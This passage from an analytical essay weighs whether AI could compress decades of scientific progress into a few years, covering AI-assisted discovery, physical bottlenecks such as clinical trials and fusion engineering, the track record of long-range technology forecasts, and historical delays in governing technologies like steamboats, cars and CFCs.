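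Narayanan and Kapoor made a more important concession in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote with the team behind AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress. Both sides agreed that if someone developed and deployed a strong form of general AI in the near future, it would not be a normal technology. This greatly narrows the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits hold while people do the slow parts, and the two sides mostly disagree about how soon AI could do those parts too.

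The two arguments also measure progress differently. MacAskill and Moorhouse count discoveries and inventions, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at effects on the economy and society. A century of invention could therefore, in principle, arrive in a decade and take another fifty years to reach most people. But some inventions, such as a new weapon, matter even if they have only one user.

### Discovery in 2026

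Mathematics needs no laboratory, so if abundant AI reasoning speeds up any field, it should speed up mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, so the pace was at least 68 times the earlier average. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859.

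This work is also cheap. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and in October released results on 372 of them, 63 percent of which were fully solved. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result.

Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between methods and applications still applies. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. One is a faster method for computing Fourier transforms, which engineers use constantly in signal processing, but the speedup is so small that he does not expect anyone to deploy it soon. He does expect some of the ideas to become useful once people or AI models understand and apply them.

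Other kinds of discovery have sped up less evenly. In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared many public records of discovery in *How much has discovery accelerated?* Reports of security flaws in software had risen sharply. The OpenSSL project, which maintains an encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August, and AI found at least 18 of the 39. But METR found no clear acceleration in seven records of algorithmic efficiency, including the strength of a chess program and the speed of software for scheduling and planning problems.

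The second result is a problem for the simple argument that AI will compress progress, because improving an algorithm is nearly all thinking and anyone can check the answer quickly. METR suggests that people may have spent less on AI for these problems, or that AI companies are keeping their best improvements secret. Either could be right, and the mathematical results from autumn show how quickly a finding from August can become outdated. Still, we can't assume that a field will speed up just because its work is cognitive.

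### AI research on AI

AI companies have the most to gain from automating research, and they are doing it first. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised Claude's work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

Even taken at face value, the 26 percent figure implies much less than a tenfold speed-up. If AI did that share of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require cutting the total time by 90 percent.

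METR's estimate of the actual speed-up is higher, presumably because Claude also helps with work that people lead. After an investigation inside Anthropic, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the gain to AI, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The blogger nostalgebraist (2026), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic could instead be getting, later, the same one-off gain that OpenAI got in 2024. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed that year, when it began training models to reason and AI agents were still too weak to help much with research. Outsiders can't easily settle which explanation is right, because METR saw internal data that it could not publish.

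If AI did cause most of the doubling, that is evidence about whether thinking can replace physical work. AI research needs computing power for experiments, and the growth of that computing power had not sped up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling therefore rules out the strictest views, on which extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra experiments. Davidson still thinks a shortage of computing power could slow progress later, and regards an accelerating feedback loop as an open question.

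In OpenAI's data, pretraining loss has also suddenly begun to fall faster. Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen, before any later training in reasoning or conversation. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

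This doesn't show that research is going seven times as fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, so it may have released a backlog of ordinary human progress all at once. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Broader measures of ability show no matching break. METR has suggested that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The loss data help MacAskill and Moorhouse's case by making it less likely that AI progress is about to stall, but they don't show that AI caused the change.

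### Better experiments and better questions

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested something close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's reply about experiments. They gave 24 human experts and 20 AI models eight AI research tasks, with at least two experts on each task. To separate judgement from programming skill, participants only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments. Each attempt had 40 hours on one powerful chip.

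The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each task (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.4). The models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. However, the quality of their final results, regardless of the time taken, has doubled about every 15 months throughout.

Halving the number of experiments a researcher needs is, for many purposes, as good as giving them a second laboratory. This result is good evidence that AI can help researchers do more with scarce physical resources. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback. The advantage comes from needing fewer rounds of experiments, so it is worth much less when a single experiment takes three years.

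Models seem weaker at deciding what to work on. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with what scientists went on to publish, and found that they matched a field's broad directions much better than its concrete approaches. Matching human choices is an imperfect standard, since a better idea might be one that nobody had. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

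Real work is also messier than benchmark tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of tasks that models can complete inside OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmark trends imply. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark figure is 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. If this gap persists, AI will take longer to replace researchers than its test scores suggest, though it may still do so eventually.

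### Steps that thinking can't hurry

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, was designed quickly but is taking years to test. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the drug's target and design the molecule, and after about 18 months, by early 2021, it had a candidate ready for laboratory and animal safety testing. It gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

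The whole process would then take roughly ten to eleven years, including the year and a half spent on discovery. Instant discovery by AI would have made it only about 1.2 times as fast. Most of the remaining time goes on finding patients, giving them the drug and waiting to see how it affects their lungs.

AI could still increase the number of good drugs. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, so doubling that rate would double the number of approved drugs from the same clinics. Companies could also test more drugs in parallel. But much medical progress is sequential, because doctors learn from one generation of treatments how to make the next. If each round takes ten years, a decade has time for only one of the ten rounds that fit in a century, however many drugs are tested at once.

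Some of this waiting is a matter of choice. Regulators authorised Moderna's Covid vaccine so quickly because governments paid for trials and manufacturing to overlap, and because so many people were catching the disease that the trials produced results quickly. Regulators could accept earlier signs of benefit for other drugs too, but they would make more mistakes. The effects of taking a drug for thirty years, however, take thirty years to observe. Anthropic accepts this in *When AI builds itself*, its paper on self-improving AI, and expects such bottlenecks to set the pace of change that most people feel, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

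Construction is similar. Power projects that began operating in the United States in 2023 had typically requested a grid connection nearly five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Engineers spend part of that time studying how a new plant would affect the grid. AI could do those studies much faster, but someone would still have to make the transformers, obtain the land and build the lines.

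MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to remove this limit eventually. If robots could build factories that make more robots, industry could grow without depending on human workers. The two describe the general-purpose robots of early 2025 as about as dextrous as "an extremely drunk person", and they expect this growth to start fairly gradually, since people would have to build the first good robots. That early phase could easily take much of the decade.

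### Fusion, quantum computing and synthetic biology

General AI would help with all three, but the share of the work that consists of thinking is very different in each:

| Technology | Mostly thinking | Building | Testing and waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | Simulating plasma, designing reactors, writing control software | Magnets, power stations, grid connections | Years of neutron damage to materials, accumulating tritium |
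| Quantum computing | Algorithms, error-correcting codes, circuit design | Making, cooling and linking large numbers of good qubits | Testing each new device |
| Synthetic biology | Designing genes and genomes, interpreting data | Making DNA, large production tanks | Growing organisms, field trials, clinical trials |

**Fusion** probably gains the least from AI within a decade. Better simulations could prevent an expensive mistake in a reactor's design, and AI might suggest a steel that resists neutrons, but engineers would still have to expose that steel to neutrons for years before using it in a power station. To supply a tenth of the world's electricity within a decade of the first plant, the number of plants would have to double every year. Breeding enough tritium to start each new plant might alone limit the industry to one doubling every two years. A design that starts with half as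 much tritium would allow a doubling every year, but the industry would then have to build hundreds of power stations in the last year or two of the decade.

**Quantum computing** should gain more. Much of the recent progress towards breaking RSA-2048 came entirely from theoretical work, some of it done with a language model's help. Quantum computers don't need clinical trials, but engineers still have to fabricate a chip, cool it and measure its errors before they know whether a design works, and each cycle can take months. IBM doesn't plan to finish Starling until 2029. AI might shorten such schedules by getting more from each cycle, much as the models in *TasteVal* did. It can't create speed-ups that mathematics rules out, so cheap, reliable machines might arrive sooner but still have a narrow range of uses.

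**Synthetic biology** varies most, because living things grow at such different speeds. *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes, so an automated laboratory could design, build and test a new strain in days. Most of the viral genomes that AI models designed in 2025 failed, but testing was quick enough that this mattered little. A round of testing takes months in mice and years in human patients. Plant breeders can grow about six generations of wheat a year under artificial light, but a farmer has to wait for a dry summer to see how a new variety copes with drought. We should therefore expect AI to speed up work on engineered microbes first, along with the chemicals and food ingredients they make, provided companies can produce these cheaply enough in large tanks. New medicines for chronic diseases would come much later.

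## The record of long-range technology forecasts

Estimates of when fusion or general AI will arrive are long-range technology forecasts. People have made such forecasts for more than a century, but only a few researchers have checked how they turned out.

### How often old forecasts came true

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight panellists rate them. They judged about 45 percent accurate, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. The panel gave some of its best ratings to the business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and some of its worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80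 percent of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, but no other field reached 50 percent. Albright attributes this to trends already visible in 1967, when computers were steadily becoming cheaper and more capable.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a higher success rate. They took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score each from 0 to 1. The average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles 0.65. But the scoring was generous, because a forecast counted as true if any country had a tested system, even if no army had adopted it. The list also contained near-opposites, such as that aircraft would have electromagnetic guns and that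 these guns would not be available on air or ground platforms, so one of the two was very likely to be right.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) also tested timing. A forecast passed if its timing error was at most 30 percent of its horizon, so a 20-year forecast could be up to six years early or late. Of 435 forecasts on many subjects, 35 percent passed. The rate was 34 percent for forecasts ten years ahead and 36 percent for those more than twenty years ahead. Since the permitted error grows with the horizon, these similar rates suggest that forecasters' errors grow roughly in proportion to how far ahead they look. Forecasts based on numerical trends passed 48 percent of the time and those based on expert opinion 16 percent, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report.

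Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions with what happened and found that specialists did no better in their own fields than anyone else. Kott and Perconti also summarise two smaller or stricter studies, by Parente and Anderson-Parente and by Fye and colleagues.

| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Varied | Under 50% |
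| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 | About 45% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 scenarios for mental health care | 30 | 72% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | 20–30 | 76% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts, with a 30 percent limit on timing errors | 11 or more | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 on many subjects, with the same limit | 10 or more | 35% |

Differences in scoring rules probably explain much of the spread from 14 to 76 percent. None of these studies penalises forecasters for failing to mention important technologies.

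Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technologies significantly less accurately than the technologies themselves. This gives some support to Bostrom, who doubted that anyone could foresee a technological revolution's long-term effects (2007; a version was published as *Technological revolutions and the problem of prediction*).

### Why most old forecasts are hard to score

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises, partly because many of the forecasts are too vague. A 1980 forecast of a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check (the actual figure was about 6.1 billion). But a 1964 prediction of "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Another 1964 prediction,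 of a central data store with "wide access" by 1991, came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions. Luu scored the predictions of several well-known futurists and found most of Alvin Toffler's too vague to score.

Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes their records hard to judge. Getting half of one's predictions right is a good record for someone who gave each a 50 percent chance, but not for someone who was 90 percent sure. Kahn and Wiener are a partial exception. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates behind their list. They also listed "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at odds between 5 to 1 against and 5 to 1 on. The top of that range is a probability of 83 percent, so they presumably gave everything on the main list a higher one. Only 45 percent proved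 correct, well below that, so they were very overconfident.

A hit rate also means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Anyone can score well by predicting that the world's population will stay above 5 billion. A fair test would compare the forecasters' accuracy with that of a simple rule, such as extending the current trend, but this is seldom possible with old studies.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments avoid most of these faults, but most questions in the largest one had horizons of only one to six months. On questions that were still about a year from closing, ordinary participants did about as well as chance. The most accurate participants, known as superforecasters, still did substantially better, but that doesn't show how they would do over 25 years.

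### Fusion came later than forecast, and AI sooner

In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* reprints a February 1968 forecast by David Rose that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years later. That would have been by about 2003, but no fusion plant supplies a grid today. A physicist who had spent 60 years in the field recalled in Physics Today that the expected wait for a reactor had grown from 10 years when the research was 10 years old to 30 years when it was 30 years old.

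Some of these dates depended on funding. A 1976 US government plan projected a demonstration reactor between 1990 and 2005 depending on the budget, and possibly never at the lowest level of funding. Actual budgets later fell below that level. A forecast that assumes generous funding isn't refuted when the funding doesn't arrive, but people usually repeat the date without the condition. Researchers who need grants also have a reason to offer early dates.

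The physicist in *Physics Today* adds that people used to make the same joke about electric rocket propulsion, which now drives hundreds of spacecraft. A long run of missed dates is better evidence that a field's forecasters are unreliable than that its technology will fail.

With AI, most recent forecasters have made the opposite mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own:

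| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

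Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97 percent in 2030, and was more optimistic than most. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since advances they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

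Some AI forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. Todd and most other forecasters underestimated what the models could do, but they correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment.

A field's forecasts can also go from too optimistic to too pessimistic, or the reverse. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who helped create the General Problem Solver, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. For decades, AI forecasts, like those for fusion, tended to be too optimistic.

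### When forecasters expect general AI

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May of when a commercial AI system would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system had to do so on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

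Both dates assume that the milestone comes this century, or more exactly that most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it has come. The median expert put the chance of that at 80 percent. We can remove the condition roughly by multiplying:

| By the end of | Chance if it comes this century | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

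The overall chance passes 50 percent in about 2057, so quoting 2050 as the experts' even-odds date overstates their confidence. But the same experts gave AI, on average, a 70 percent chance of being at least as important as electricity by 2040. They evidently think AI can transform a civilisation without meeting such a demanding definition.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the top AI laboratories, expect general AI much sooner, within one to four years. But Sarma and colleagues define general AI less strictly than the panel does, as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, so the two sets of dates aren't directly comparable.

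Company leaders benefit when investors believe them, but they also see unreleased models, and their forecasts were better than the superforecasters' over the 18 months Todd examined. The panel's short-term forecasts did badly again this year. All three groups gave median forecasts of between 3 and 4 hours for the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. METR announced a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. This record is a reason to give earlier dates more weight than the panel does, though it doesn't show that 2050 is wrong.

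Definitions account for some of the disagreement. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The first date was 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. However, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that experts disagreed considerably even when answering identical questions. This disagreement made up about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half.

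### What extending a trend can do

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a method that needs no experts. They assumed that a technology's cost changes by a steady percentage each year, plus random shocks that accumulate. They then went back through the records of 53 technologies and made over 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, using only data from before each forecast. The formulas are roughly:

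forecast cost = current cost × e^(μτ)

typical error in the logarithm of cost ∝ K × √(τ + τ²/m)

Here μ is the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost, K is the size of the yearly shocks, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of past data. The errors grew with time much as the second formula predicts. The method's main advantage over expert opinion is that it gives a forecaster a tested estimate of how wrong the forecast may be.

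Solar panels cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, and their price had been falling by about 10 percent a year. Extending that trend gives 15 cents in 2030. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5 percent, which implies a 95 percent range for the 2030 price of about 2 cents to $1.14. Each end of that range is about twenty years of average progress away from the central forecast. For transistors, whose costs fell much faster relative to their year-to-year variation, the equivalent gap is only about six years. This probably helps explain why Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers were so accurate.

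By late 2024, Chinese factories were selling solar panels for about 10 cents a watt, below the central forecast for 2030, though many were losing money at that price.

The method works less well than this suggests when nobody knows whether a technology will improve. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no clear fall, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known to leave nuclear power out. For decades, experts also underestimated American nuclear costs by a factor of about three.

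Trends in use are riskier to extend than trends in cost. Farmer and Lafond noted that solar's growth rate, if it continued, would take it to 20 percent of energy consumption by 2027. An International Energy Agency scenario had solar panels supplying 16 percent of electricity in 2050. Solar reached about 7 percent of electricity in 2024, so it has grown much more slowly than the trend implied, but now looks likely to outpace the agency's scenario.

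Forecasters have no past prices for fusion electricity to extrapolate from. They have plenty of data on AI, but have to choose which trend to believe. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the new rate continued.

### How wide a range of dates should be

People usually give forecast ranges that are too narrow. Carlini (2025) asked people for 90 percent confidence ranges on questions about AI's progress. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so different from one another that no outcome could fall within more than half of them.

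Mullins's results allow a rough estimate of how wide a range should be. Only 35 percent of events came within 30 percent of the forecast horizon, and forecasts were about equally likely to be early or late. If errors are proportional, so that taking twice as long as forecast is as likely as taking half as long, an 80 percent range should run from about 0.42 to 2.4 times the central estimate:

| Central estimate | 80 percent range |
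|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 to 12 years |
| 10 years | 4 to 24 years |
| 25 years | 10 to 60 years |
| 50 years | 21 to 120 years |

The latest date is nearly six times as far away as the earliest. These ranges are approximate, because some of the failures were events that never happened and some of the forecasts were not really about timing. With Fye and colleagues' success rate of 14 percent, the ranges would have to be much wider. A forecast for a technology that may never arrive also needs a separate probability that it never will.

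In Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away*, one researcher gives the timeline for fusion as "a decade or five", which is about the right range. The field's forecasts have mostly been too early, so a reasonable estimate is that the first plant to sell electricity regularly will do so between the early 2030s and the 2070s, with some chance that fusion never competes on price.

The middle half of the panel's dates for general AI runs from 2039 to 2065. Applying the same rule to the panel's median of 2050 gives 2041 to 2064, so the panel's range is about as wide as past errors warrant. But its centre may well be too late, and the company leaders' dates fall almost entirely outside the range. An 80 percent range that gives weight to both groups would start in about 2028 and run into the 2060s.

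## How long governance took to catch up with earlier technologies

Forecasts of new technologies are so unreliable that governments often wait to see what a technology does before they regulate it. This makes sense only if they can act quickly once they know its effects. The histories of steamboats, cars, nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and ozone-depleting gases give some idea of how long governments take to respond.

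### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Law usually changes more slowly than technology. Legislatures deadlock, agencies must follow long procedures to change a rule, and court cases can last for years. As a result, some new technologies are covered by outdated rules and others by none. The legal scholar Gary Marchant and others call this the pacing problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up.

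Faster lawmaking would not be enough, because lawmakers also need to know which rules to make. In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this difficulty, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a government could easily change a technology's course but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

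Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) point out in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that his remedies get much less attention than the dilemma. He advised governments to rely less on prediction and to favour technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. In practice, this means keeping several options in use, preferring many small units to a few large ones, and proceeding in small steps.

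Collingridge also listed some signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. The fusion plants now planned would have all of these, while solar panels have almost none. But small units can lose economies of scale. Genus and Stirling also note that he said little about how people with less power could influence such decisions. His advice seems easier to apply to power stations, which governments often commission, than to software that a company can release to everyone at once.

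### Five cases, counted two ways

The table gives each delay twice, from the technology's first use and from the first recognised harm. For recombinant DNA and for CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, the second figure counts from scientists' first warning, because it came before anyone had measured damage. The steamboat dates come from Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

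| Technology | First use | First harm or warning | Response | Years from first use | Years from harm or warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, US | 1807 | Deadly explosion, 1816 | Act of 1838 | 31 | 22 |
| Steamboat boilers, US | 1807 | Deadly explosion, 1816 | Act of 1852 | 45 | 36 |
| Cars, US | 1896 | Pedestrian's death, 1899 | Vehicle safety act, 1966 | 70 | 67 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Hiroshima, 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 23 | 23 |
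| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | Scientists' warning, 1973 | Asilomar meeting, 1975 | 2 | 2 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | Scientists' warning, 1973 | US guidelines, 1976 | 3 | 3 |
| CFCs | About 1930 | Scientists' warning, 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 57 | 13 |

These figures depend on which law or treaty is counted as the response. American states were setting speed limits and licensing drivers in the early twentieth century, so cars did not go 70 years without rules. The 1966 act was the first to let the federal government set safety standards for the cars themselves. For nuclear weapons, the first major treaty was the 1963 ban on most kinds of test. Counting from that treaty would shorten the delay to 18 years.

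The cases are also hand-picked, and each of them eventually got a response. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* reviews environmental and health hazards for which effective action often came decades after the first credible warning, and sometimes over a century after. In one of the worst cases, Britain had clear warnings about asbestos by 1898 but did not ban the last type in general use until 1999. That collection is biased in the other direction, toward long delays, because its editors were looking for lessons from late action. The range from 2 to 70 years therefore shows what has happened, but an average of these cases would mean very little.

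### Observing, interpreting and responding

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, writes about AI-controlled robots, but the analysis is useful for older technologies too. Public institutions have to observe a technology's effects, interpret them and respond. Liu names three delays that can result:

- **Observational lag** lasts until authorities can reliably see what the technology is doing.
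- **Institutional lag** lasts until they act on what they see.
- **Distributive lag** lasts until help reaches the people who lose out.

By Liu's definition, a delay ends only with a substantive response. That would include an enforceable duty, a formal investigation or funded support, but not public statements or early consultations.

Splitting the historical delays into observing, interpreting and responding shows that they had different causes:

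| Technology | Years observing | Years interpreting | Years responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, to 1852 | 9 | 20 | 16 |
| Cars | 3 | 43 | 24 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Recombinant DNA, to 1976 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| CFCs | 44 | 0 | 13 |

Steamboat boiler explosions were easy to see, but even engineers disagreed about the cause. Some thought that water inside the boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. In 1830 the US Treasury agreed to pay for experiments by the Franklin Institute, a society of engineers and craftsmen in Philadelphia. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry, disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a slow build-up of pressure could be just as deadly as a sudden one. They reported in 1836, which is the end of the period of interpretation in the table.

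People saw the deaths in car crashes but mostly blamed drivers. In 1942 Hugh De Haven published a study of people who had survived falls from great heights. It suggested that the body can withstand a violent impact if something spreads the force. The design of a car's interior could therefore decide whether its occupants survived a crash. This idea took 24 years to reach federal law.

By contrast, almost nobody was looking for harm from CFCs, which seemed harmless at ground level and did their damage high in the atmosphere. The chemist James Lovelock found about as much of one CFC in the air as manufacturers had ever made, which implied that almost none of it was breaking down. Rowland (2018) describes this discovery as the starting point for the 1974 research on CFCs and the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Sunlight would eventually break the gases apart in the upper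 atmosphere, releasing chlorine that would destroy ozone.

In four of the five cases, the response came 13 to 24 years after experts understood the problem. Such a delay might be tolerable for a technology that takes 80 years to change an economy, but it is longer than the decade into which AI might compress a century of progress. The boundary between interpreting and responding is a matter of judgement, though. Someone who considered the ozone theory unproven until scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985 would count 11 years of interpreting and only 2 of responding.

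### A law's date is not its effect

The U.S. Congress passed its first steamboat law about ten weeks after the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing at least 150 people. The *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required a boiler inspection every six months. But inspectors only had to give an opinion on whether the boilers were sound, and their only pay was a $5 fee from the owner for each inspection.

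Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, compared explosions with the distance people travelled on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. They found no measurable effect of the 1838 act. The much stronger 1852 act required inspectors to test each boiler every year at one and a half times its working pressure, and let them license engineers. It also created nine supervising inspectors appointed by the president, according to Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*. After it passed, explosions per mile travelled were about 65 percent lower than Langlois and colleagues' model would otherwise predict. They found no similar drop when they tested for one starting in 1848 or 1850.

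However, explosions per mile had already fallen by about 80 percent between the late 1820s and the years around 1850. Few people noticed because travel grew so fast. These rivers had about 4 explosions in 1825 and 16 in 1852, but passengers and crew travelled 40 times as far in 1852. Some of the fall after 1852 may also be due to better equipment, including a pump that came into wide use just before the act and kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was stopped.

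Car safety has a similar history. From the mid-1920s to 1957, American deaths per mile driven fell by about 3.4 percent a year, according to figures that Langlois and colleagues reproduce. They fell by less than 1 percent a year over the next decade and then by nearly 5 percent a year between 1967 and 1977. The federal vehicle safety act of 1966 probably helped, but a lower national speed limit from 1974 must explain part of the improvement. Federal rules required seat belts in new cars from 1968, yet only about one in seven people in front seats wore them in the early 1980s. In 1984, New York became the first state to require people to wear them.

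Simple comparisons of safety before and after regulation can be misleading. Eguiluz and colleagues, who defend the EU AI Act, credit regulation with contributing to a more than 1,000-fold improvement in airline safety since 1959. But jet engines and navigation also improved greatly over the same period, so the figure does not isolate the effect of regulation.

Treaties can take even longer to have their full effect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty may well have limited the number of nuclear states, now nine, but it did not stop existing ones from building more weapons. The world's stockpile grew until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads. Because CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, scientists expect ozone over Antarctica to recover to its 1980 level only in about 2066, 79 years after the Montreal Protocol was signed.

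### What the quick cases shared

Recombinant DNA had the shortest delay by either measure, and the delay for CFCs was fairly short after scientists warned of the danger. Several features of these two cases might explain the shorter delays, but the slower cases rule out some of the simpler explanations.

An agreement is easier to negotiate when few actors are involved, but they still have to want it. Only a small number of laboratories could do recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and one company, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. Governance took longer for nuclear weapons and cars, even though only five countries had nuclear weapons in 1968 and three companies dominated American car manufacturing.

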